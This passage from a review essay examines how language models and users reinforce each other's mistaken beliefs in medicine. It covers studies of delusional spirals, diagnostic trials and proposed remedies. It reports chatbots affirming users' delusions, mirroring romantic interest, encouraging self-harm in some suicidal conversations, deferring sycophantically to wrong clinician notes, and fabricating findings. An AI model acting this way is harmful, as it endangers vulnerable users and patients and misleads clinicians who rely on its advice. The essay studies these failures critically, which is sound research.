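This is the best evidence against a general tendency for chatbots to push people towards extremes, but it applies poorly to the man with chest pressure. The ready-made opening message described the task, so the chatbot normally had the relevant facts. It could raise a counterargument because nobody had left out a detail like his aching arm. The participants had also only just formed their leanings, and none of the tasks involved a decision about their own health. An average can also hide harm to a few people, and a medical loop could be dangerous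 even if it were rare.

### Long conversations with delusional users

The most extreme reports of mutual confirmation come from mental health. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their relatives connected with a chatbot. Some believed they had made great scientific discoveries, and all treated the chatbot as conscious at some point. One died by suicide. Among messages whose model the researchers could identify, most came from conversations with GPT-4o.

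In the logs, both users and chatbots contributed. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages. After either party expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as others. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

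These correlations do not establish a cause. Romantic messages might prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to write them. Moore and colleagues had no data on the users' official diagnoses or mental health outcomes. They labeled the messages with another language model, which agreed only moderately with human readers.

The logs also can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues mention a separate review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That number depends on whether patients told their psychiatrists about a chatbot and whether the psychiatrists wrote it down.

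*The Dynamics of Delusion* draws on the same conversations, so the two papers do not provide separate sets of cases. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the people in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers used statistical models to predict each message from the earlier ones. A model in which the chatbot could influence the person predicted the messages much better than one in which it could not. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the person by nearly half, about as much as the person's own earlier delusional messages did.

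This is a measured two-way relationship between real users and language models, but prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment. If a person hints at a belief they already hold, the chatbot spells it out, and the person then agrees, the chatbot's message will seem to have caused the belief. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment could settle the question of cause, but deliberately provoking long delusional episodes would be unethical.

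Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the suspected process "bidirectional belief amplification". Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Their account follows the conversation route. They suggest that people who are isolated, or who form firm beliefs on little evidence, may be at greater risk. Two members of the team have seen similar patterns in their own patients in Britain, but they acknowledge that it is hard to infer a cause from such reports.

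The team also simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's, and vice versa. As in the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, no people took part, so the result doesn't show how a paranoid person would react to the model.

### The missing medical experiment

None of the studies described so far let a language model and real patients, call handlers or clinicians influence each other over several rounds and then measured the effect on a medical outcome. The trial by Everett and colleagues had real physicians but only written cases. The chatbot experiment at a Chinese hospital had real patients, but the conversations were very short, and the researchers did not vary what the patients believed. The delusion logs contain long conversations but no clinical outcomes.

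Researchers could adapt the number puzzle to written cases, because it would be unethical to let a chatbot that might confirm the wrong diagnosis advise someone having a real heart attack. Participants who suspected reflux would be given further findings about an invented patient. For one group, a chatbot that knew their suspicion would choose the findings, and for another, the findings would come from a fixed list. A third group would choose for themselves what to ask about next. Comparing this group with the chatbot group would show whether the chatbot made participants' errors worse or only failed to correct them.

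## Trials of whether people decide better or worse with a model

If consulting a model usually made its biases and the user's reinforce each other, people who receive its ordinary advice should often do worse than people who do not. Trials of unaltered advice can test this prediction because the advice contains the model's own mistakes, at the model's own rate. In the trials with planted errors, researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong.

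### Ten scenarios for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten short scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

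The models did well when the researchers gave them the full text of the scenarios, but less well when participants described the scenarios to them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

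With each model, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants using a model chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

The result for conditions is in the direction that mutual reinforcement predicts, but the result for level of care is not. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. If the chatbots had been confirming people's hopes that nothing was wrong, their users should have underestimated the urgency more than the control group did. GPT-4o's users underestimated it slightly less, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

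The trial also does not meet the loop test, because people in the control group could use the internet and so were not deciding alone. People could make worse decisions with a chatbot than with the NHS website, but still make better ones than they would with no help.

### Where the right answer got lost

According to the table, a model given the whole scenario would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 typical cases. In conversation with participants, it would name one in about 69, and participants would include one in their final answers in fewer than 35.

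The first loss occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

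The second loss comes from advice that participants received but did not use. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

It is harder to tell from these data whether the chats reinforced false beliefs, because the researchers did not ask participants what they thought beforehand. Some conversations contain hints of it. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Two participants seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident". But others steered the conversation away from a model's mistake,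 and one apparently held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it.

The three failures can also overlap. The man with chest pressure leaves out his aching arm because he believes he has reflux, and he might ignore a suggestion about his heart for the same reason. A transcript would show the omission or the ignored suggestion but not the cause. Many omissions in the trial probably had a simpler cause, since the scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history and participants had to guess what mattered. Participants had not already explained away symptoms of their own, so the trial may understate how often a belief is the cause.

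Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. This is a further reason to doubt that effects measured with simulated patients, as in the study by Zuo and colleagues, would be the same size with real patients.

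The conversations took place between August and October 2024. Newer models may generate better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but the second would fall only if users also became better at recognising a good suggestion.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Physicians in an early trial also got little or no benefit from a model that outperformed them. *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

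Later trials built the model into the work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and, in 140 randomly chosen consultations, displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Doctors also put the correct diagnosis first more often with the assistant, but that 9.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

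The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations, but the doctors could not see its suggestions, so the trial can separate advice that changed a doctor's mind from the same errors both would have made anyway. The last row of the table is a calculation from the published counts, which assumes that a doctor's correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the assistant's suggestion was also correct.

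| Consultations | Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant not wrong | Matched its correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Assistant wrong | Matched its wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Assistant wrong | Correct | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

The doctors gave no diagnosis before they saw the advice, so nobody can count how many individual judgements it corrected or made worse, but the differences between the columns give an estimate. Good suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 18 percentage points, and wrong suggestions lowered it by about the same amount. The doctors did better overall because the assistant was wrong in only a little over a third of consultations. However, the counts are small, and the increase in diagnoses that matched wrong suggestions was not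 statistically significant.

Doctors who never saw the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (the 40% in the hidden column). Some of these cases would mislead anyone. But the assistant's only input was the conversation, and the doctor's questions determined what the patient talked about. A doctor who suspects reflux and asks only about meals could, without naming reflux, lead the assistant to suggest it. When the assistant then displays "reflux", the doctor may take it for an independent opinion.

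The doctors who could not see the assistant's advice also could not look anything up, so the trial probably overstates the assistant's benefit over ordinary practice. The cases were deliberately hard. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Cardiologists and inherited heart disease

*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, by O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), reports a trial that used real patients' records. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 people with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system based on a language model. That cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and discuss it with the system. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

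The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. The assisted assessments were better mainly in their management plans and further tests. Missing or incorrect diagnoses were about equally common in both groups, according to a summary of the subspecialists' comments.

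These figures show the net change in flawed judgements, but not how many the model corrected or how many it made worse. AMIE's help corresponded to 12 fewer assessments with errors out of 107. It might have corrected 13 and introduced errors into one, or corrected 22 and introduced errors into ten.

Some of AMIE's advice could have made a cardiologist's judgement worse. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a fabrication by AMIE that was probably clinically significant, and this figure excludes any fabrications they didn't notice. In one case AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging reports, and withdrew it when the cardiologist questioned it. A cardiologist who already suspected that abnormality might have had no reason to question it. In 52.3% of cases, the cardiologists said AMIE had increased their confidence.

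### Specialists who diagnosed first and revised later

Researchers need diagnoses from both before and after the advice to count directly how many wrong judgements it corrects and how many right ones it spoils. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior hormone specialists in China diagnosed 82 difficult published cases, then diagnosed them again after reading the output of PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the medical literature.

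PULSE's leading diagnosis was correct in 57.3% of cases. The specialists were correct in an average of 34.6% of cases alone and in between 47.6% and 56.1% after reading PULSE's output. Each specialist corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, so more than half of the errors remained, partly because PULSE was often wrong itself.

All five specialists gained more correct diagnoses than they lost, and the paper describes changes from a correct to a wrong diagnosis as rare. But the published figures imply a substantial loss for the most experienced specialist, who, working alone, got 38 cases right and 44 wrong. This doctor then corrected at least 35.4% of the errors, or at least 16 cases, which would have brought the total to at least 54 if none of the original 38 had changed. Since no specialist finished with more than 46 correct diagnoses, this doctor must have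 changed at least eight of the 38, or about one in five, from correct to wrong.

After reading PULSE's output, the specialists were nearly always wrong when PULSE was. PULSE missed 35 of the 82 cases, and the specialist was also wrong in 32 to 35 of them (39.0% to 42.7% of all cases), so the specialist caught at most three of its mistakes. Many of the cases both missed were presumably too hard for the specialists even without PULSE's advice.

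PULSE was not given the specialists' opinions, so those opinions could not have influenced its wrong answers, and there was no feedback loop. The shared errors arose because the cases were difficult and the specialists deferred to PULSE.

Six other doctors, three specialists and three residents, had PULSE's output from the beginning. They were about as accurate, with 45.1% to 62.2% of leading diagnoses correct, but agreed with PULSE less closely. They were right when it was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases. This is surprising, since one might expect doctors to be more independent if they form an opinion before seeing advice. Huang, Ling and colleagues suggest that late advice pulls doctors strongly towards the system's answer. But the two groups were different people, and a few independent-minded doctors could account for the difference.

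### Deferring to a stronger model

Deferring to a model makes sense if it is much more accurate than the person. The clearest case for deferring is MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of physicians (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). It starts with the patient's main complaint and decides what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system's benchmark, which turns 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into such encounters.

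*Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good at ...* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of these cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On emergency department admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Microsoft's researchers expect a smaller gap with specialists. A system from OpenAI has also done well on real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose records led the system to suggest, correctly, that lupus was causing the illness.

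If a generalist always adopted MAI-DxO's answer, their correct diagnoses would rise from about 36 to 83 in 100 cases like those from the journal. The two averages aren't enough to work out how many of the doctor's wrong diagnoses the system would correct and how many correct ones it would replace with wrong ones, because that depends on whether the doctor and the system fail on the same patients.

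| Where MAI-DxO fails | Errors repaired | Correct judgements spoiled | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the doctor fails too | 47 | 0 | 17 |
| Independently of the doctor | 53 | 6 | 11 |
| Only where the doctor would succeed | 64 | 17 | 0 |

Deferring to the system works equally well on average in all three rows, but checking its answers could help more in some rows than in others. In the last row, a doctor who compared the system's answer with their own could in principle catch every error. In the first row, the doctor's diagnosis is wrong whenever the system's is, and if both are wrong in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.

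The argument for deferring to the system also assumes that it reaches its answer independently. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and worked without a physician's notes, and such notes can improve a model's answer or mislead it. The cases were also simulated. If MAI-DxO asked the man with chest pressure about his arm, he might tell it, but he might also say that he had slept on it badly.

### A gain on average and a loss for some

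Nearly all of these results contradict the prediction that people often do worse with a model, but they do not rule out that a loop harms some patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 90 see a doctor with an open mind, and a model raises these doctors' accuracy from 60% to 80%. The other ten see a doctor who already has a wrong diagnosis in mind and whose questions steer the model towards it. These doctors would correct themselves in four of the ten cases without the model, but do so in only two when it supports their diagnosis. Overall accuracy still rises from 58% to 74%, even though the ten patients whose doctors started with a wrong diagnosis are half as likely to be diagnosed correctly.

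A trial of ordinary size would miss this harm. Among 260 consultations, 26 would belong to the harmed group, 13 with the model and 13 without. The expected number of correct diagnoses in that group would be about three with the model and about five without.

In the Spanish trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter (95% confidence interval for the loss 0.6 to 16.3). Some of this difference is probably a statistical artefact, so the loss is weaker evidence than it seems that advice spoils judgements doctors would get right alone. The researchers ranked the cases by how well the doctors without advice had done, and only about three such doctors saw each case. If doctors get a case right 80% of the time, all three will get it right about half the time, and the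 case will then count as one of the easiest. Doctors with the assistant who also get it right 80% of the time will seem to do worse. The same effect exaggerates the gain on the hardest cases.

A loop depends on what the user believes at the start, so sorting cases by difficulty is also an indirect way to look for one. The trials of the copilot and AMIE and the trial with the public let users influence the model but did not record their initial beliefs. The PULSE study recorded the initial diagnosis but did not show it to the model.

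## Ways to weaken the loop

Developers, clinicians and patients can interrupt the loop by changing what information the model receives, who gives an opinion first, how the user treats the advice, or the records and ratings that shape later models. Researchers have mostly tested remedies on one link at a time, so even a large improvement in one link shows only that the whole loop might weaken.

### Instructions for a model with a biased patient

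Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions on the models that had done badly with their biased patient. The first was to watch for bias in the patient's account. The second was to consider all relevant medical aspects before answering. The third, the step-by-step instruction, was to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding. They also tried a remedy in which the model interviewed the patient, but the reasoning model o1-mini read the conversation and chose the diagnosis. The table shows how each remedy changed accuracy with the biased patient, in percentage points.

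| Model | Correct without a remedy | Bias warning | All relevant aspects | Step by step | Separate reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 | +38.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 | +30.3 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 47.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 | +19.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 | +18.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
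| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 | +9.7 |

Asking the model to consider all relevant aspects was the only method that helped every model. It takes almost no effort, and it restored more than half of the accuracy that GPT-4o lost when the patient was biased, but only about an eighth of what GPT-3.5 lost. Gains were reported only for the biased patient, so part of the improvement may have come from better diagnosis in general.

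The step-by-step instruction made four of the six models worse. Facts and opinions may be hard to separate because a biased account is mostly made up of plausible symptoms. When the man with chest pressure says that the pressure began an hour after dinner, he is stating a fact and also arguing for reflux.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, did not help either. Suppose a patient's account leads a model to give reflux a 60% probability and a heart attack 40%. At the normal setting, the model will still name the heart attack in 40% of its answers, but at the lowest setting it will name reflux every time. In the biased consultations, lower temperatures reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points. They made GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly more accurate with the standard patient, but did not consistently help with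 the biased one.

The separate reasoning model brought the largest gains, partly because o1-mini was better at diagnosis than the models it replaced. The drop in accuracy from the unbiased to the biased patient is a better measure of how well this arrangement resists bias. That drop shrank from 39.0 to 14.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but grew from 8.5 to 12.4 for GPT-4o.

Some of the bias therefore passed through the transcript, which included the first model's replies as well as the patient's words. When o1-mini interviewed the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points and was more accurate with the biased patient than any of the pairs. Zuo and colleagues prefer the pair because reasoning models are expensive and less fluent in conversation, but they did not measure the pair's speed or cost, or patients' satisfaction. They also did not test a transcript without the first model's replies.

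Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested two instructions based on research on how people decide under uncertainty. One was to form a first explanation and revise it when facts contradicted it. Across ten versions of ChatGPT and 45 descriptions written by real patients, one instruction raised accuracy from 63.3% to 66.7% and the other to 67.6%. Most of the gain came from patients who could safely look after themselves, for whom accuracy rose from 13.4% to 24.6% and 29.8%. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so an instruction that makes a model more likely to recommend staying at home needs testing on many more before someone with chest pressure could rely on it.

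Developers can also assign a copy of the model to argue against the first diagnosis. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) had four copies of GPT-4 play a medical team that included a critic and a senior doctor. They ran each of 16 cases in which cognitive bias had misled real doctors five times. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, and after the discussion the leading diagnosis was right in 57. However, the copy that made the first diagnosis was instructed to jump to conclusions, which left plenty of room for improvement. Because no first diagnosis was right, the study also could not show how often a critic leads the team to abandon a correct one, which is a concern because models often change their answer when a user merely expresses doubt.

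### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies on the same 61 difficult cases they had used to show how a clinician's notes steer a model. One remedy began the notes with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". The other used the model's standing instructions to describe the clinician as inexperienced and prone to errors. They tested the remedies separately and together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash.

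All three versions recovered the diagnoses that the models had missed because of misleading notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, listed the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of runs without notes, 67.3% with misleading notes, and 73.0% when those notes began with the statement of uncertainty. The remedies also preserved the benefit of expert notes. They were less effective at moving the correct diagnosis to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on this measure, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all, so a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis might see no difference.

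A doctor who is confident but wrong will not add a statement of uncertainty to a note, but hospital software could add one to every note. The results with expert notes suggest that this would do little harm when the doctor is right, although those notes contained the answer, which made the test easy.

The remedies also reduced how often the models repeated harmful next steps from the notes. The table gives averages for the three models, and the figures with a remedy are averages over all three versions.

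| Potential harm | In at least one of 20 runs, no remedy | With a remedy | In more than half of the runs, no remedy | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

GPT-5 improved least on the most dangerous steps. It repeated 47.5% of the severe steps in at least one of 20 runs without a remedy, and between 39.3% and 47.5% with one, depending on the version. For potentially fatal steps, it repeated 40.7% without a remedy and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

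Lopez and colleagues do not identify the cause, but their way of counting may explain much of it. A step counts as repeated even if it appears only once in 20 runs. A step that appears in 20% of answers has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. If a remedy cuts its frequency to 5%, the chance is still 64%. A fourfold drop in frequency can therefore look like a reduction of only a third. For severe steps, the averages in the table fit this explanation, since they imply that with a remedy, fewer than 2% of these steps appeared in more than half of GPT-5's runs. GPT-5 might also have proposed some of the dangerous steps without any notes, and a warning about the clinician would not remove those.

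The evidence is too limited to show whether the remedies worked for potentially fatal steps. There were only 27 such steps, and before any remedy, the three models together had consistently repeated just three of them.

### Keeping only the advice that a model repeats

Lopez and colleagues also combined the 20 answers to each case, keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of them. Across all 21 configurations, this filter reduced the average share of the notes' potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. In ten configurations, none remained. The filter kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps and discarded 20.5%. The models had never repeated the rest.

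The comparison overstates how much the filter would help a doctor, who normally asks once. The 32.1% includes steps that appeared in only one of 20 answers, which most doctors would never have seen. Like a lower temperature, the filter also removes occasional errors and makes frequent ones more consistent. A step that appears in 10% of answers will almost never pass the filter, while one that appears in 80% will nearly always pass. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which copied bad advice consistently, therefore still repeated about three in ten of the potentially fatal steps.

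Twenty answers take about twenty times as much computing as one, although a hospital can generate them at the same time to keep the wait short. Lopez and colleagues did not test the filter with doctors reading the results. The filter's main drawback for patients is that it loses about a fifth of the helpful steps, which could include an unusual but necessary test.

### Who gives an opinion first

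A clinician who consults the model before forming an opinion gets an analysis which that opinion has not influenced, but may then anchor on it. Deciding first keeps the clinician's opinion independent of the model, but the clinician may pass errors in that opinion to the model along with the case. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 physicians to see GPT-4's analysis before answering and 43 to answer first, then consult GPT-4 and revise their answers.

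| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then model | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | not applicable |

Physicians scored higher with the model's analysis than without it, whether they saw it before or after making their own assessment. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the decisions that matter most for a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

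Physicians who decided first still gained from consulting the model. Their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases afterward and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, because the unaided scores in the table are the same physicians' first answers. Deciding first also seemed to take longer, by 57 seconds per case. That difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

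The model-first order worked well in the trial because GPT-4 was considerably better than the physicians, so anchoring on its analysis usually helped. The same order did badly in the mammography experiment, where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the system's output preserves a record of the doctor's own judgement, but it does not ensure that the doctor keeps to it. In the PULSE study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with the system more closely than a different group of doctors who had its output from the start.

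Seeing a model's work first does not always change what doctors do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers searched the specialists' notes for signs that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could barely distinguish notes from assisted and unassisted consultations, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about the average consultation, but the search could have missed a few cases in which specialists copied the chatbot's errors.

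### One emergency call in both orders

Suppose the man with chest pressure phones a health helpline instead of waiting until morning. He says his reflux is back, sounds short of breath, and mentions the ache in his arm only when the nurse asks. The nurse types a summary for a model and must choose between an ambulance and a clinic appointment. The table shows what could happen if the nurse's opinion influences the model's, or the model's influences the nurse's.

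| What each would conclude alone | Nurse first, then model | Model first, then nurse | Separately, then compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: reflux. Model: heart attack | The nurse adds "probably reflux" to the summary, the model agrees, and he gets an appointment | The model's warning changes the nurse's mind, and he gets an ambulance | They disagree, and he gets an ambulance |
| Nurse: heart attack, because of his breathing. Model: reflux, because the summary omits it | The nurse has already recognised the danger, and he gets an ambulance | The nurse accepts reflux and discounts his breathing, and he gets an appointment | They disagree, and he gets an ambulance |
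| Both: reflux | Appointment | Appointment | Appointment |

Separate judgements avoid the trade-off because neither the nurse nor the model can influence the other before their opinions are compared. The comparison exposes an error only if the two disagree, so it misses an error that both make, as in the last row.

The benefit of sending an ambulance whenever either the nurse or the model suspects a heart attack depends on how often both miss the same patient. In an invented example, the nurse alone would miss 20 of 100 heart attacks and the model would miss ten. If their errors are independent, they will both miss only two. If the model's ten are all among the nurse's 20, they will both miss ten. The rule also sends more unnecessary ambulances. If, in the same example, each would wrongly send one to 20 of 100 callers with reflux, together they would send 36, again assuming independence.

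The comparison also takes time, mostly to read the model's answer and resolve disagreements, since the model can work while the nurse is still talking to the caller. A nurse who is already sure that the man needs an ambulance should send one without waiting for the model.

The copying in the trial by Everett and colleagues showed that an instruction is not enough to keep the judgements separate. When physicians decided first, the system also left out the planned comparison of the two opinions in 10% of cases.

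Software can keep the model's first answer separate from the clinician's opinion by sending the model the case alone, saving its answer, and sending the clinician's opinion only in a second request. The web tool *Diagnostic Teammate*, which cites the trial, works this way and labels who suggested each diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever a model combines the two opinions. A saved first answer would at least let the clinician see whether the model had changed its answer. The trial did not include this arrangement, so its benefit over either order has not yet been measured.

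### Helping users judge the advice

References may help a doctor check a model's answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

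| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician gives up the right answer | 8% | 65% |

Physicians accepted far more of the model's advice, both good and bad, when they judged that a source supported it. The gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad advice shrank from 26 to 12 percentage points, so they were worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The sources may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see its sources as supporting it.

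A list of alternatives has a similar drawback. In an experiment described in HealthManagement.org's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were especially likely to follow GPT-4's wrong leading diagnosis when it came with a list of other possibilities. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnostic performance. Asking users to name an alternative before they see the model's list may work better, but the experiment did not test this. Softer wording, such as a flag instead of an instruction, may pass on less bias, but it also makes good advice less influential.

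Reminding doctors of their responsibility can help if the reminder appears when they and a model disagree. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 Chinese physicians diagnosed ten cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who received reminders when they and the model disagreed got 71.7% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group (difference 12.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). A general statement that the physician bore full responsibility barely changed accuracy (59.6%). When the statement divided responsibility equally between physicians and the AI's developers, accuracy was 49.6%, although this drop could be due to chance.

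Each group had only 24 physicians. The reminders also appeared only when the physician's diagnosis differed from the model's, and otherwise the physician moved straight on to the next case. Such reminders would never appear in mutual confirmation, where the physician and the model agree on the same error.

A second check by other models, such as the traffic-light ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, does not have this gap. Physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher when they were shown both the ratings and ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, but the trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. The check requires running three more models for every recommendation, and these models may catch planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

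The evidence for training is weaker. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* left it unclear whether a 20-hour course had helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a shorter exercise in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. They became more accurate with the chatbot, which shows that its advice was useful but not that the lecture made them better at rejecting errors. Simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were much harder to mislead, but real users may forget a warning when they like the answer.

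### Better questions for patients

Patients could weaken the loop by describing their symptoms more fully before the model answers. Zuo and colleagues suggest symptom checklists and guided questions. On a form for chest symptoms, patients might report whether the pain spreads to the arm, jaw or back, and whether they are sweating or short of breath, before saying what they think is wrong. The man with chest pressure would then have to report his aching arm or deny it. He could also ask the model what else might cause his symptoms and which causes would be dangerous to miss, instead of asking how long antacids take to work.

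Zuo and colleagues did not test such checklists. A checklist would bring out symptoms a patient had left out, but it might not change a firm belief, since the patient can still blame an ache on sleeping badly. Long checklists also take time, and asking about every possible warning sign would send some healthy people to hospital. In an emergency, a few questions about the most dangerous causes would probably be more useful than a complete history.

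Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* proposes that an AI help patients who do see a doctor arrive with their observations, "what remains uncertain" and questions to discuss. The doctor could then consider the ache without first arguing about reflux. This too is a proposal without a measured effect, and it would not help patients who decide not to see a doctor.

### Expert review of ratings and records

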